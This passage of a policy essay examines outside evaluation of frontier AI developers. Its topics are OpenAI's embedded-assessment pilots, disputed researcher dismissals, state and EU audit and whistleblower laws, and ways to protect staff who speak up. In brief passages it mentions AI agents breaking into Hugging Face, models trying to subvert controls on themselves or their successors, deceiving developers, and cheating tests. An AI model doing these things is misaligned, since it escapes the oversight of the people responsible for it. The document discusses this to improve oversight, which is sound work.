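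To protect their secrets, the companies considered having employees watch the embedded teams at work. This would make it harder to copy a secret file, but an engineer would probably tell an evaluator less about her worries with a company observer in the room. The companies also considered barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, which protects secrets without making staff less willing to talk.

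### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, during these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni says he worked on the Hugging Face case.

All three say that OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. In Wang's case, OpenAI's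 stated reason was that she had read an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, and that she told the executive at once when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express prints in full, OpenAI's research leaders said that the company had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. They said that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with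 an outside evaluator.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI says that it keeps employment matters private, and it hasn't published the findings of its investigation. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment. Both sides could be sincere, with OpenAI believing that Korbak told METR things he shouldn't have and Korbak having believed that his job allowed it. The researchers' letter to OpenAI says that the company was developing its internal policies for the investigation as it went along, which would make such a misunderstanding more likely. A misunderstanding wouldn't explain the other violations that OpenAI alleges, or show whether the company also wanted to get rid of three critics.

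The letter says that the dismissals left other staff "afraid to speak" and unsure what they were allowed to do, particularly with outside experts. This evidence is indirect. It comes from three former employees who were in dispute with the company, and the published reports include no supporting account from a current employee. But the claim is easy to believe under either version of events. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for talking to METR, his colleagues have an obvious reason to avoid METR. Cautious colleagues will also avoid it if OpenAI dismissed him for breaking a rule it hasn't explained to them, because they don't know what the rule forbids.

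OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations and would keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. Written rules on what can be said to an evaluator would probably reassure staff more, because an engineer could check before a meeting whether a subject was allowed. An anonymous survey could show how many staff are afraid, but its results could be compared with earlier ones only if OpenAI had already asked the same questions.

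### Four agreements in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company offered them some of the resources its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. Each group's access depends on its agreement.

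METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a process in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, and will see saved models, records of what the model did in training and testing, and reports from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI has acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. According to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second study, of the monitoring itself, but not yet on its scope.

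Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six Apollo evaluators will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they occur when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone would notice them in the models' reasoning. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

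Transluce, a nonprofit, has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It says its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, checking how well the company's own tests catch deception, manipulation and models that cheat to get a high score. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Other developers and evaluators could easily copy this rule, since a list of refusals needn't reveal any secrets and gives a company a reason not to refuse without good cause.

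Transluce controls its own report, subject to redactions, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so the public could miss the most important findings. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear its complaints about access. The full evidence therefore reaches people with authority over the company without being disclosed to competitors. But a board may not act on it. The executives at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant left after INPO took its criticisms to their board, but by then the regulator had already shut the plant. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

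Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to evaluation. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, and its researchers will monitor training runs and help OpenAI find and fix faults. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work may well make the models safer, but it is not an independent check on OpenAI.

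### How far this is from employee-like access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the assessments covers what it sees as an embedded evaluator's main job, checking whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

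OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is a fair reason to start with small pilots. A company that has never had outsiders in its offices for four months can't know which safeguards it needs, and Slack messages contain staff's private remarks as well as trade secrets. It is a weaker reason for keeping the subjects narrow, because METR could have looked at several incidents in the same secure room where it will look at one training run.

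OpenAI made these voluntary agreements under pressure. It had signed the accord, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI developers, and California had just sued the company. OpenAI cited the accord in its announcement. Similarly, firms disclosed violations more readily under the EPA's Audit Policy when they thought they might soon be inspected. If the pressure fades, OpenAI can let the pilots expire. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, about three weeks after Altman had publicly offered them much more.

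### What an employee can tell Apollo

Apollo is one of the assessors that can interview staff, so its terms best show what an OpenAI employee can safely tell an evaluator. Apollo may talk freely to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

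Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for two weeks during training because it kept raising false alarms.

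1. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish it.
2. Apollo can also look for other evidence, such as a two-week gap in the monitor's logs. If it finds the gap, it can publish that without an attestation.
3. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds nothing, Apollo can report only that it asked for an attestation and didn't get one, and what this means for its conclusions.

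The rule is sensible because the engineer may have misremembered or be repeating something she heard secondhand, and a false accusation in a public report would be hard to take back. A formal statement is also better evidence than a remark, because the company has to answer for it if it is untrue. Apollo can report a refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

But Apollo can hardly ask OpenAI to confirm something without revealing what it has heard. If OpenAI approved twelve people for interviews and only three of them worked with that monitor, it would suspect those three. An unapproved colleague who brought Apollo the same news would be exposed sooner, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before hearing the details. Even if the engineer trusts Apollo completely, she may tell it only what she would say in front of her manager, especially after the October dismissals.

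Apollo can partly protect the engineer, as an inspector can test every valve in a room to hide which one a worker reported. It could check the logs of every monitor before asking about any of them, or put the question on a list with twenty others. This works for events that leave a trace in records Apollo can see. If a manager told the team in a meeting not to write a concern down, there would be no log of it, and Apollo couldn't publish the account on the engineer's word alone.

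## Mandatory audits and protected staff channels at AI developers

A developer can let the November agreements lapse when they end, but Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 under a law known as SB 315. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In Europe, officials can examine a developer's models without being invited.

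| Law | Outside check | Who chooses the checker | Right to interview staff | Protection for staff who speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | The developer, which also pays | None stated | Safety staff, for reports to certain people |
| California SB 53 | None required | – | – | Safety staff, who can sue over retaliation |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | – | – | None in the Act |
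| EU AI Act | Commission may evaluate a model | The Commission | None stated in the articles on evaluation | The EU's general whistleblower directive |

### Auditing a company against its own plan

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rules to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft, but the company decides what to promise on each. The auditor mainly reports whether the company has kept those promises, so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

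The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether this would rule out Faculty, whose parent company earns money by selling Anthropic's tools. An auditor may also soften its report so that the developer hires it again the next year. Gujarat's auditors had much the same incentive, and Illinois has adopted neither the random assignment nor the back-checks that made them more honest.

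Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that no such profession exists yet.

The Act requires the developer to show the auditor all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer can make her read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The Act refers only to "materials" and doesn't state a right to interview anyone, so the developer could refuse interviews. The auditor could argue that she can't make the assessment of internal controls that the Act requires without asking staff how the controls work in practice.

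The state also sees less than the auditor, because the developer sends it a redacted copy of the auditor's report. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

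### Talking to the auditor

Illinois legislation protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training models instead may not be protected if she tells the auditor that her company skipped a test its plan required.

Even if she does, the Act protects her only when she reports to either of two state authorities, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect reports to the auditor or to journalists. The engineer could get protection by telling the attorney general instead, but that wouldn't help the auditor.

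The Act forbids retaliation but sets no civil penalty for it and creates no private right to sue. An engineer who lost her job would probably have to rely on another law, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act, which remains in force. The Act also seems to cite the wrong section when it exempts covered employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests. It cites section 30, but employees make those reports under section 20. A court might well apply the exemption despite the error, but a nervous engineer may not want to depend on that. These points are inferences from the text, which no court had interpreted when the governor signed it in July 2026.

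Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the company's investigation, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. Regular updates could reassure people who doubt that speaking up will change anything. But the audit covers the Act's section on safety plans, not the one on whistleblowers, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the channel works.

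### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 gives employees a stronger remedy. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says that covered employees can sue over retaliation, ask a court for an order against the company and recover their legal fees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. That burden of proof would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals. SB 53's list of who can receive protected reports is close to the Illinois one, so an employee in Tomek Korbak's position might have protection for warning his managers about a serious danger, but probably not for what he told METR.

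California enacted two more laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), concerns independent verification organisations. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's press release, these organisations assess AI systems under a voluntary scheme and must remain independent of the companies they assess. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can stay out.

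The other law regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. A registered auditor can't seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. Legislators dropped an earlier provision that would have banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit. By comparison, the FAA agreed to two-year restrictions on former inspectors after the Southwest case. AB 1405 also forbids auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers, which probably protects the auditor's own staff more than the developer's.

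New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, though workers there may have protection under other laws.

DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan pair of legislators in Congress has released a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act", and cites it as a sign that others are considering independent audits. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill introduced in 2025, would let people who report AI dangers or violations complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law's audit requirements are at least as strict. Congress could still override the Illinois law directly.

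### Investigators who don't need an invitation

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The developer doesn't choose these experts, so they needn't worry about being rehired by it.

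Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can hold a structured dialogue with a developer before making formal demands. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This escalation resembles the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The Act's articles on evaluation don't give the Commission's experts an explicit right to interview staff, so they may have to rely on documents, tests and staff who volunteer to talk. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report violations of the Act, including contractors and former employees, and the Commission runs an encrypted channel for anonymous tips.

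The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, has taken a more adversarial approach. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency can demand documents and compel people to testify under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. A developer that had misled the public about its safety tests would have good reason to fear these powers.

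Compelled testimony should work best on problems that investigators already suspect. They can ask whether a company ran a test it advertised, but they may not know to ask about a monitor that somebody switched off for two weeks. Mine managers in New South Wales became guarded and brought in lawyers after the Gretley prosecutions, and AI executives may well do the same. If so, an embedded evaluator could hear less during the investigation, even though she has no part in it. But the investigation may also have helped persuade OpenAI to let evaluators in at all.

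### Proposals for stronger audits

More than 40 researchers described a more demanding kind of audit in January 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify a developer's claims and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors would get access to training processes, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to how much certainty an audit is meant to provide. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

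- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- Level 2 adds more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the company. The paper wants the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't technically or organisationally feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

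Most of the audits described so far depend a good deal on the company's honesty, and under this scheme they can't rule out that the company has deceived the auditor. An Illinois audit could reach level 2 if the auditor made full use of her right to documents and the company let her interview staff, but the Act doesn't guarantee this.

Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, and call for urgent exploration of alternatives to payment by the audited company. Under their proposal, developers could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. A separate body would audit the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the accounting firms that audit American listed companies. It could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks if it repeated some of the auditors' work. Several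 of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from more auditing, though this doesn't make their criticisms of current practice wrong.

Stein and colleagues would divide the work differently. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access. Government testers don't depend on a developer's business, and developers may find it easier to trust them with secrets than to trust a firm that also works for a rival. But most governments would need far more specialists than they now have. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds.

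Banking provides a model for continuous supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners at the largest American national banks all year and pays for them with fees from the banks it supervises. An AI developer could host government examiners on the same terms. They would notice changes that a yearly audit misses, and the developer couldn't choose or dismiss them. They would also get to know its managers well. Supply-chain auditors recorded slightly fewer violations at factories they had visited before, so the examiners' agency would need to send a second team occasionally.

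Developers could also strengthen their own checks. Jonas Schuett, in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), proposes a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, and suggests that it could also receive whistleblowers' concerns. Internal auditors can see secrets that a company would not show outsiders, and they work there every day. But they are employees, so managers can pressure them through pay and promotion, as at Boeing. Their reports would be more useful to the public if an outside auditor could read them.

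### What AI staff say about speaking up

AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns staff have, what stops them from speaking up, and what happens when they do. They can skip any question, including which company they work for.

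AIWI doesn't ask for names, so to keep impostors out it recruits through channels where it can partly verify who people are, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory answers. On the survey's website, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the form. This may be harmless timing data, but a worried researcher could reasonably want to know what is collected before answering.

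The survey's page gives no results, but AIWI plans to publish a report. People who respond to a campaign group's survey are probably more concerned than their colleagues, and an open invitation gives no reliable response rate. AIWI says it won't compare companies, which removes one reason to answer dishonestly but means an auditor couldn't use the results to decide which developer to examine first.

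In separate research, AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. So some staff would rather take a concern to a journalist than keep it inside the company. The cases don't show whether fear is growing, because a rise in their number could also come from more problems or more reporters asking about them. The Illinois Act wouldn't have protected these disclosures to the press.

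Some British employees of Google DeepMind have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, citing the Washington Post, reports that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause. It came to light in October 2026 after two researchers resigned over the company's military work. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, published the wording from his 2024 agreement and wrote that it had no exemption for protected whistleblowing.

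British law overrides any contract term that tries to prevent a protected disclosure, but an employee may not know this or may not want to test it in court. "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee told the Post. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google has since removed the lifetime restriction from new hires' contracts. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, current staff want the company to delete the clause from existing contracts too. This would be easy to do, and would reassure people more than a promise that a later executive could withdraw. The contract clearly contains a restriction, but the evidence that anyone has stayed silent because of it comes from a few employees' accounts of how they and their colleagues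 feel.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers in an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. But the survey asked about concerns over "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the 82% could include people who didn't challenge an exaggerated sales demonstration. "AI workers" could also mean anyone from a researcher at OpenAI to a programmer adding a chatbot to a shopping site. Readers would need to know the sample size, how the agency found respondents and whom it counted as an AI worker before applying the figure to frontier developers.

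Mousicos reports that, of those asked why they had stayed silent, 42% feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing shares in the company. Most factory workers don't have shares to lose. If an AI engineer would forfeit $2 million in shares on dismissal, even a 1% chance of dismissal costs her $20,000 on average, a hundred times what it cost the worker with the broken valve.

### Which industrial findings carry over

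None of the industrial studies included AI developers, so the last column is inference. The advice in the fourth row has only indirect support even in factories.

| Finding or practice | Condition behind it | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them | Many people have similar incidents, and reporting protects them from a real penalty | Mostly not |
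| Auditors became more honest when a central pool paid them and others repeated their readings | Enough auditors, and measurements that others can repeat | Partly |
| Firms disclose violations when a penalty waiver comes with a threat of inspection | A good chance of detection and a fine worth avoiding | Perhaps in the EU, hardly in Illinois |
| Interviewing many workers of the inspector's choice hides who spoke | A right to choose, and many people who could know | Rarely |
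| Repeated anonymous surveys show where staff feel pressure | Groups large enough to hide individuals, and the same questions each time | For whole companies, not for small teams |
| Inspections reduce injuries | A record of injuries to compare | No |

A neutral reporting body would have trouble hiding who had reported. NASA can publish an account of a confusing airport approach because hundreds of crews have flown it. If a similar body described a fault in a developer's largest training run, others in the industry could narrow the source to a few companies, and the company itself would recognise the incident. The body could wait until it had several similar reports before publishing, or ask every developer the same question without revealing that anyone had reported a problem.

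It would also need to protect staff from retaliation by their employer. The FAA's immunity is a promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but an AI engineer is more likely to fear her employer than a regulator. Lawmakers could borrow the NRC's idea of a "holding period" and require the company to keep paying her and vesting her shares while a retaliation claim is pending. They could also add auditors to the list of people she can safely report to.

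Central payment of auditors should be easier to arrange. Illinois will already charge large developers for the cost of running its law, and legislators could let the state hire auditors with those fees. Central payment may matter more for AI than it did in Gujarat, where an auditor who offended one plant had hundreds of others to work for. If there are only five large developers, an auditor who offends one could lose a fifth of the market. Random assignment would be less effective, though, because if there were only four qualified auditors, each developer would get the same one again a quarter of the time.

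Back-checks would do most to make auditors report technical results honestly, because a second team can repeat a test on a saved version of a model, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. An auditor's judgement that managers take safety seriously can't be checked in the same way, so auditors could still be lenient about management.

### Fines that are too small to waive

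The model of self-testing shows why a waiver would do little under the Illinois Act. Suppose a test costs $2 million in computing and staff time and has a 30% chance of revealing a fault that would violate the developer's safety plan. Repairing it would delay a product and cost $20 million. If the developer doesn't test, the state has a 30% chance of discovering any fault.

cost of testing, with the fine waived = $2 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $8 million

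expected fine without testing = 0.3 × 0.3 × fine

At the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation, not testing costs a developer $90,000 on average. Testing would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded about $89 million. Under the EU's limit of 3% of turnover, the Commission could fine a company that much if its yearly turnover was more than about $3 billion. These costs are invented, and a developer has other reasons to test, including lawsuits, its reputation and its staff's concern about the risks. But the example suggests that Illinois should raise its penalties before it offers to waive them.

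The duty to report incidents creates a similar problem. Illinois developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade the company's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents to report than one that hardly looks. Regulators should therefore treat a high number of reports with the same caution as Edmondson's error counts, and ask how thoroughly each company searched.

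### Small teams and no injury record

If only eight or so people understand a monitoring system, a manager trying to work out who told the auditor about a fault has few suspects, even if the auditor interviewed all of them. The auditor therefore often does better to search the company's records for faults first.

Surveys run into the same limit, since Norway's minimum of 25 answers would rule out separate results for a team of eight. An independent body could combine the answers of people who do the same job at different companies. If five developers each had a monitoring team of twelve and half the staff on each team responded, there would be 30 answers, enough to publish under the Norwegian rule. Auditors would learn whether people in that job tend to feel pressure to stay quiet, but not which company was responsible. A company-wide survey of thousands of staff every year or two could track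 changes much as Norway's does, provided that someone outside the company runs it and the questions stay the same.

AI developers have no record comparable to workplace injuries, so it will be hard to tell whether any of these measures work. Researchers could detect the effect of California's random inspections because hundreds of workplaces had injuries every year. Illinois will publish yearly totals of critical safety incidents from 2029, but there may be very few. If audits halved the true rate from four incidents a year to two, and incidents occurred independently, there would still be about a 27% chance that the year after the change had at least as many incidents as the year before.

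Until there is a better measure, auditors could record what share of the faults they find the company had already disclosed. If a company had disclosed three of the ten faults found last year and eight of the ten found this year, its staff and managers are probably disclosing more. Ten faults is a small sample, and auditors may miss the same faults as the company. But they can start counting at the first audit, without waiting for a disaster.
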